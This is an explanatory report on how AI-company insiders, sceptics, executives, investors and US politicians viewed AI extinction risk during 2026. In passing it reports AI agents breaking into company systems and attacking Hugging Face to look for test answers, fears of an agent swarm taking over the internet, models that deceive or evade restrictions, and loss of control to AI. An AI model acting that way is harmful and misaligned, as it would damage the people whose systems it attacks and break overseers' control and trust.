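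People had left AI companies over safety before, but this resignation was unusual because current employees publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

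Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is one insider's impression, and no published staff survey has tested it. The next day, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee, and warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

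Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar announcement, when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lichtenberg also points out that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true. So Coxon's larger audience is no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike.

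Coxon's posts are good evidence of what his colleagues believe, but weaker evidence of whether they are right. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), but he valued the posts for showing how people at the two companies think.

### "Slower than it otherwise could be"

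Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that since the summer AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and no better behaved. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

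Amodei still thinks people were wrong to want a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers had models that did misbehave. He thought an extra year or two of working on them before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

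The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
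3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Roughly speaking, the harder a step is, the more it would slow Anthropic down. Letting evaluators in doesn't slow research by itself, and the steps that would slow it need the cooperation of rivals or governments.

Altman took a similar position that weekend. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he said companies should coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation, and that pacing did not mean stopping, "But it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also acknowledged that AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk, the head of xAI, pointed to his 2014 warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

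At the United Nations Security Council on September 23, Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei called badly managed AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The White House's science adviser told the meeting that worries about control did not justify new global governance.

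Amodei was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the overall pace of AI, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The people who disagree

LeCun has not softened his view since leaving Meta. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was "deluded", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

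Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. In August he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he told CBS there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. He called predictions of doom irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He also prefers existing laws to new regulation of AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

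Huang is among the industry figures who have spoken of artificial general intelligence as arriving, so his optimism does not come from thinking that AI is weak. He also takes nearer dangers seriously. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that Nvidia moved in October to help prevent further break-ins by AI agents. His two statements are compatible, because a company can lose control of its agents without the world ending. But certainty that the risk is exactly zero needs a strong argument, and calling the warnings unscientific only shows that the case for them is unproven.

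The numbers that people in the industry give are also less opposed than they look:

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", with no date |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | AI causes human extinction, with no date |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | AI ends the world by 2030 |

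Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036 and Huang's only until 2030, so someone could think extinction nearly impossible over the next four years and quite possible over the following six. Huang clearly doesn't hold that view, but he gave his 0% in reply to Coxon's talk of "the end of the decade" more than to Hubinger.

Two other industry sceptics made their best-known statements earlier. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, compared fear of evil AI in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued the same year, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, that AI is code which people own and control, and that expecting it to want to kill us is a category error. His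 claim applies to an AI that hates people, but it doesn't apply as well to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, which didn't need to hate anyone to look for its test answers there.

Meta is no longer clearly among the sceptics. When Zhao signed the July statement, he wrote that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He said this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", but did not say that they include extinction.

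### Who should be in charge?

In November, company leaders disagreed over whether people should ever deliberately hand power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

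This argument is partly about what counts as a catastrophe. AI could take control of humanity's future by force, or people could vote to hand over that control. Someone who expects superintelligence to govern well might see the handover as a success, while others might see it as the disaster that safety work is supposed to prevent, even if nobody dies. So people at the same company could all worry about AI and still disagree about what they are trying to avoid.

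### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics offer two explanations for the warnings, both based on self-interest. One is hype, since a product that could end the world sounds very powerful, which attracts investors. The other is regulatory capture, in which large companies ask for costly rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Huang said that the leaders who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations of both kinds.

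The timing of the warnings looks suspicious, but it can't show whether they are marketing, because a sudden jump in what AI can do would produce both a product launch and frightened employees. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June and was reportedly aiming for October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people read Hubinger's post as an attempt to promote the listing through fear, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. OpenAI's leaders were voicing alarm in the same week that they released GPT-6 Astra.

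Coxon says executives tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Axios' reporters, who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, also found them increasingly scared. If the warnings were hype, the people who give them should be calmer in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but no leak has yet shown an executive laughing at the public for believing the warnings.

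If the warnings were hype, they should also stop when the speaker has nothing left to sell. Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still has a financial interest because he owns equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

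The content of the warnings is also strange for an advertisement. A company might attract investors by saying its product is dangerously powerful, but probably not by saying it has no plan for controlling the next one. Both companies will have to describe such risks in the documents they give investors before going public.

If the companies were instead seeking regulatory capture, they would lobby for strict rules. OpenAI's record doesn't fit this well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. He said that technology companies have long told the public one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a policy for reporting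 serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he would prefer to have any policy at all, since there currently was none. A company that expected strict rules to crush its competitors would have welcomed the audits, so OpenAI's lobbying looks more like that of an ordinary company that doesn't want outsiders telling it what to do.

The capture theory fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic does ask for binding rules. The rules Amodei describes are aimed at frontier companies, so they would mostly constrain Anthropic and its largest rivals, not start-ups. Still, a coordinated slowdown would suit whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei presents such a slowdown as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He replies to the charge of capture that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years even though this gets it accused of hype and capture.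 But safety advocates thought the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn was weaker than the main bill already there.

The evidence suggests that most of the people giving the warnings believe them, and that their companies' lobbying follows commercial interest at least some of the time. Neither tells us whether the warnings are true, since people can be sincere but wrong, or correct about something that it benefits them to say. For example, a tobacco company that admitted in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer would have been right, whatever its reasons.

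### Why they keep building

People who keep building AI despite thinking it has a 10% chance of killing everyone most often say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because less careful companies would carry on. Marks says the companies continue for this reason and because of commercial pressure. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

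Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% while two companies race. Each thinks it is the more careful one, so each believes the risk would rise to 25% if it quit. If both slowed down, the risk would fall to 5%. Neither sees any point in quitting alone, so the risk stays at 20%, although both would much prefer to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this situation, which explains how people can sincerely ask governments to restrain them while they continue to race.

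But the argument depends on the 25% figure, and the two companies can't both be the more careful one. A company that quits also removes some of the competitive pressure that makes its rival cut corners. If that effect were large enough, the risk after one company quit might be 15%, and staying in the race would be a mistake. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pushing ahead.

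Amodei replies that Anthropic makes its rivals safer by taking part, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because it has adopted a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. That is true, and it supports building AI carefully, but it gives no reason to think that the current level of care is enough.

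Both companies also hope to use more powerful models to work out how to make later models safe. If that works, stopping now would take away the best tool for solving the safety problem. The risk is that the companies will find out it doesn't work only after they have built a dangerous system. Pachocki shares their hope but thinks no company has alignment and monitoring good enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

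So far the companies have acted on their fears while continuing to compete. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated. Yet on August 28 OpenAI started training a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. Anthropic has since begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised, and he says the company has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

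Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence doesn't meet this condition, since people without a plan can still believe they will find one.

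## What do business leaders outside the AI industry believe?

Most chief executives buy AI but don't build it, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of them think it could cause human extinction. The usual figure, that 42% of CEOs think AI could destroy humanity, comes from a single poll of 119 people in June 2023. Larger and more recent surveys of executives have mostly covered what AI might do to their companies or countries in the next year or two. These surveys suggest that executives worry about AI mainly as a business problem, but they can't show how many also think a catastrophe is possible.

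### The 42% poll

The 2023 poll took place at the Yale CEO Summit, an online, invitation-only event run by the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld. The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, and executives from drug, media and manufacturing companies. Egan first reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. Of the respondents, 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said it could in ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

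Egan's headline kept the word "could", but other coverage was less careful. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) said that a large number of CEOs believe AI "will destroy humanity", and called the 42% a "vast majority". The difference between "could" and "will" is large, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity. By that standard, AI researchers were probably more worried than the CEOs. The researchers' median estimate a few months later was 5%, though it wasn't limited to the next ten years.

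The 42% was about 50 of 119 respondents, all of whom had accepted an invitation to one professor's event, so it is also wrong to report the result as "42% of CEOs". They answered a few weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. A poll of different executives, or of the same ones six months earlier, could have given a very different number.

The answers that Egan reports, "five years", "ten years" and "never", also leave out the common view that AI might destroy humanity, but later than that, in thirty years for example. Some of the 58% may have chosen "never" because it was the closest option.

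In a separate question, 42% of the CEOs said the potential catastrophe from AI was overstated, and 58% said it was not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated. They might have been thinking of a smaller catastrophe, such as mass unemployment, or they might have answered quickly. A journalist could have used the same poll to report that 58% of CEOs were not worried about AI destroying humanity.

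The CEOs agreed much more about the benefits, with 87% saying that the opportunity from AI was not overstated. So at least 29% must have thought both that the opportunity was not overstated and that AI could destroy humanity within ten years.

### No repeat

Yale doesn't appear to have published the extinction question again, and no comparable poll of CEOs seems to have come out between 2024 and early December 2026. So nobody can tell from polling whether the break-ins and warnings of 2026 changed executives' minds about extinction.

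At the Yale summit in June 2024, executives mostly talked about AI as a tool. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes a robot that makes tortilla chips for the restaurant chain Chipotle, and simulations that helped the grocery chain Kroger halve its checkout times. James Quincey of Coca-Cola, who had taken part in the 2023 poll, discussed using AI in call centres, sales and marketing. Speakers also raised some dangers, including attacks on AI models, loss of public trust and AI's energy use. By September 2025 the summit's poll covered other topics, and 80% of the CEOs thought President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve was not in the country's best long-term interests (Fortune, 2025).

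The CEOs may still have been worried about extinction without saying so, since few executives would speculate about the end of the world at a conference in front of customers and shareholders. But if many of them had considered the risk urgent, Sonnenfeld, who had called the 2023 results "pretty dark and alarming", would have had good reason to ask again.

### AI as a business problem

The Conference Board, a business research group, surveys executives every year about the year ahead. Its anonymous survey for 2026 ran in October and November 2025 and received answers from 1,732 senior executives, including 771 CEOs. Tonello's *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* reports that 30.3% of the CEOs named AI as a societal, demographic or technological change that could hurt their business, more than named any other change in that category. Among board members, the figure was 39.2%.

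The question was about harm to the respondent's own company during 2026, so someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2035 would have had no reason to choose AI. A headline such as "CEOs fear AI more than climate change" would therefore be roughly accurate but misleading. Tonello attributes the result to worries that companies are adopting AI faster than they can manage it, with uneven returns, a shortage of skilled staff and changing rules. This is the Conference Board's interpretation, but it fits the rest of the survey. The Conference Board's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* reports that AI and other technology was also the CEOs' top investment priority, chosen by 42%.

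Some of the CEOs' concern about AI is concern about regulation. Tonello writes that executives ranked new AI rules alongside more traditional governance risks, because the rules differ from place to place and companies don't know how regulators will enforce them. So a CEO who names AI as a risk might be afraid of the laws that safety advocates want. Counting such answers as fear of catastrophe would misclassify opponents of regulation.

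### Thirtieth or fifth?

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, surveyed 1,302 people from its own network about risks to the world for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The survey ran in August and September 2025, and only 38% of respondents came from business. The others were mainly academics, officials, and staff of international organisations and civil society groups, so the results reflect the views of a well-connected international elite more than those of business leaders.

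For a separate survey between March and June 2025, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country. The American results come from Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns*. AI's place depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Who answered | Rank of "adverse outcomes of AI" |
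|---|---|---|
| Which one risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026? | The Forum's network | 8th of 33 |
| How severe will each risk be over two years? | The Forum's network | 30th of 33 |
| How severe will each risk be over ten years? | The Forum's network | 5th of 33 |
| Which five risks most threaten your country in the next two years? | US business leaders | 4th of 34 |

AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either thought AI's dangers were still distant or counted them under other risks, such as war and misinformation. AI ranked eighth for 2026 but thirtieth over two years, which may be because a small group was much more worried than everyone else. Only 4% of respondents, or about fifty people, chose AI as the most likely cause of a crisis in 2026.

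"Adverse outcomes of AI", which ranked fifth over ten years, covers much more than existential risk. Respondents only scored the severity of these outcomes from 1 to 7, so a person who feared mass unemployment could give the same score as a person who feared extinction. In its press release, the World Economic Forum linked the ranking to anxiety about jobs, society and security. The report does discuss loss of control, which it calls "the ultimate threat to societies", and describes how people could gradually hand over power to AI systems without any sudden takeover, but that passage is the Forum's own analysis rather than a survey result.

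American business leaders ranked AI fourth, behind an economic downturn, declining health and misinformation. That was high by international standards, since AI made the top five in only 20 of the 116 economies and came first in three. Marsh's *Societal and technological threats rise on G20 business leaders’ risk agendas* (2025) reports that executives across the G20 group of large economies were mainly concerned about the economy, public services, jobs and misinformation.

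### After the warnings

All of those surveys took place before the events of summer and autumn 2026, but one later poll gives some idea of how executives reacted. Between September 21 and October 5, the Conference Board and the Business Council surveyed 131 CEOs of Fortune 500 companies. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reports that their concern about AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months. Of these CEOs, 94% named cybersecurity among their top AI-related concerns.

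Concern about cybersecurity is a natural response to a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies' systems, but it is hard to classify. It can mean worry about criminals using AI to steal customer data, which is an ordinary business concern, or about AI agents attacking without being told to, which is closer to loss of control, though on a much smaller scale than an existential catastrophe.

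The CEOs mostly kept their spending plans despite being more worried. Peck also reports a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 89% of American CEOs expected to employ more people over the next three years as AI created new business. This suggests that few of them expect a disaster in that time, but it is weak evidence about whether they see a small chance of one, because someone who thought catastrophe had a 5% chance would still make plans that assume it won't happen.

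A business leader can believe that AI is powerful and still be relaxed about it. Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the telecoms company Verizon, expects AGI within 18 months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*, quotes his prediction of "the collapse of the 21st century in the next five to 10 years", by which Schulman meant that a century of progress would fit into a decade.

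### What investors were afraid of

Stocks fell on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 1%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed only 0.56% lower and that the broader S&P 500 lost 0.48%. Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil prices were rising after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, bond yields had jumped, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week.

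The differences between companies are more informative than the overall fall. Nvidia lost more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) argues in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that a slowdown would hurt Nvidia, which needs other companies to keep buying chips, but could raise those companies' profits by reducing their spending. Investors who suddenly feared an AI catastrophe would probably not have pushed up the share prices of three companies that develop AI.

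Investors also had a financial reason to dislike the idea of a slowdown. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. In ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026), some analysts treated the new scrutiny of AI as a risk to the market. An investor could fear what the warnings might do to share prices while thinking the warnings were nonsense.

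Still, the small fall doesn't show that investors reject the risk of extinction, because share prices are a poor measure of how likely they think it is. Suppose an investor comes to believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Selling shares for cash would offer no protection, since cash would be worthless too, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that the market will crash. Prices should respond more to a catastrophe that people would survive, such as a cyberattack that shut down banks for a month. The market's reaction gives little sign that the warnings made investors think such a catastrophe was much more likely.

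An insurer's refusal to cover losses from AI wouldn't show that it fears extinction. It might refuse because a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, and it has no need to exclude extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The risks that companies list in their financial filings are also hard to interpret, because companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that shareholders might later sue over. A mention of AI could refer to copyright, cyberattacks or a competitor with a better chatbot. A bank or an airline would provide stronger evidence of concern if it named loss of control specifically and spent money preparing for it.

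## What do elected politicians in the United States say?

By the start of 2026, very few members of Congress had said anything about existential risk from AI. Since the summer's break-ins and the September warnings, some have demanded a pause or mandatory testing. President Donald Trump first called the danger a hoax and later accepted that AI needs some careful handling, though he still opposes strict regulation.

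### Every member of Congress, scored by a chatbot

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, scores every member of Congress on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about existential risk and how much they focus on competition with China. In January, one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, then scored each member. To score highly on existential risk, a politician had to see AI as a danger to humanity and not only to the United States.

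Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the rest, the post counts "roughly 20" who took AGI seriously. It names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who caucuses with the Democrats.

The AGI scores showed no visible party split when plotted against a measure of each member's ideology. The existential risk scores showed little pattern either, except that most of the highest scorers were Democrats. The author's notes on the 21 members show a clearer difference. Ten of the eleven members on the Democratic side, counting Sanders, showed at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, one of whom was a "maybe". The other six Republicans talked mainly about losing to China. Both parties had members who expected very powerful AI, but they tended to fear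 different things about it.

Most members who discussed AI brought up China. On the scale for this question, 50 meant that a member mentioned China as one consideration among others, and 100 meant that competition with China was the only reason for their view. The most conservative members were more likely to score near 100.

The author calls the scores noisy, checked only some of them by hand, and found at least one small mistake in a quotation. Some labels rest on very little evidence. For example, the author counted Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, as worried about safety on the basis of "very limited public statements". A member with no quotes may have strong views that Claude didn't find, or may never have thought about the subject.

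Even perfect scores would measure only what politicians say, which can differ from what they believe and how they vote. The data also predate the attack on Hugging Face, the resignation of Jacob Coxon and the November midterm elections, so the number of members who take AGI seriously is probably higher than 21 now.

The post also notes, under the heading "Those who know the technology fear it," that three of the members strongest on AI safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia is taking a master's in machine learning in his seventies. But three people are too few to support the heading, and all three are Democrats. Beyer presumably enrolled because he already thought AI was important.

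### Members who want restraint

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want the most drastic action. On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. His prepared remarks cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of human extinction, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). The speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

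Sanders doesn't claim to know that extinction is likely. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him conceding that the experts' fears may be misplaced and adding that he "would rather be safe than sorry". He would probably want to slow the industry down even if there were no risk of extinction, because he has other concerns about AI. In 2025 his office warned that it could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and he has campaigned for a moratorium on data centres.

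The best-known Republican in this group is Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, who has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". In September 2025 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, a much weaker measure than a ban.

Several Democrats also want AI companies to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois says this requirement should apply "whether it's American AI or Chinese AI". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said in September 2026 that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. *What Washington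 Says About AGI* also lists Foster, Lieu, Beyer and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut as worried about safety. Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally".

Some members of Congress sound worried but haven't proposed anything. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account carried by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he too wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Crane's question doesn't show that he believes AI is an existential risk, though he probably wouldn't have asked it if he thought the idea was absurd.

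### China first

Some members of Congress expect powerful AI but fear China winning the AI race more than the technology itself. They include Rick Crawford of Arkansas, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, all Republicans. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, also appeared to hold this view in her statements up to January.

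Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was already making this argument in 2016, when he warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

Someone can hold this view without thinking AI is safe, because the more powerful a person expects AI to be, the more frightening it is for a rival government to get it first. But the benefit of coming first depends on how hard AI will be to control. Coming second could be a disaster if the country that builds superintelligence can reliably control it. If nobody can, coming first wouldn't help, because an American system that escaped control would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Mace's ranking of the risks therefore depends on judging that loss of control is unlikely, or at least that China winning is worse.

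Concern about China can also be a reason to negotiate. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders compares such an agreement to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worries about both safety and China.

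### Present harms, and silence

Most members who spoke at the April roundtable focused on problems they saw as already here. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal employees might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether using AI to put a real person's likeness into pornography should be illegal. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was afraid that AI might refuse to let American forces kill people because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. This worry is also about control, although most safety advocates worry about AI that kills without orders rather than AI that refuses orders to kill.

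These members may also think extinction is possible. What politicians raise first shows their priorities, as it did for the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, praised AI's potential to cure diseases. But he had no faith that Congress would act in time and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to something much worse.

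It is hard to find members of Congress who say outright that an AI catastrophe can't happen. Those who oppose regulation more often don't mention the possibility. In *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that AI offers "a quantum leap in the quality of life for all mankind" and that less government involvement would be better. He could believe that the risk is zero or that regulators would make it worse. The president has dismissed the risk more clearly than any other elected politician.

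### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and published it on September 23. It would do three main things:

1. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI.
2. It would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them.
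3. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls among the tools.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people would use the term AGI for a system that only matches humans. The definition also covers any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

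The part of the proposed ban with the most immediate effect would prohibit anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying an AI system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to modify its own functions, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

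*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use, and that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The objection about existing models is convincing as a reading of the text, but it isn't necessarily a reason to reject the bill, since someone who thinks current models are already dangerous might want to ban them. But Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and voters who hear "a ban on superintelligence" probably don't picture the models of 2026.

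The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors think it now has. Casar also complained that advanced AI "is less regulated than the average food truck".

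*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". A ban goes far beyond what *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

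Other people who want action on AI think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but that he wanted "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause lasting years might be necessary, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Casar had heard a similar complaint, including from people in the technology industry, about a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement.

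The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats, who won the midterms, will control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. But many Democrats may not support it, and Trump could veto it.

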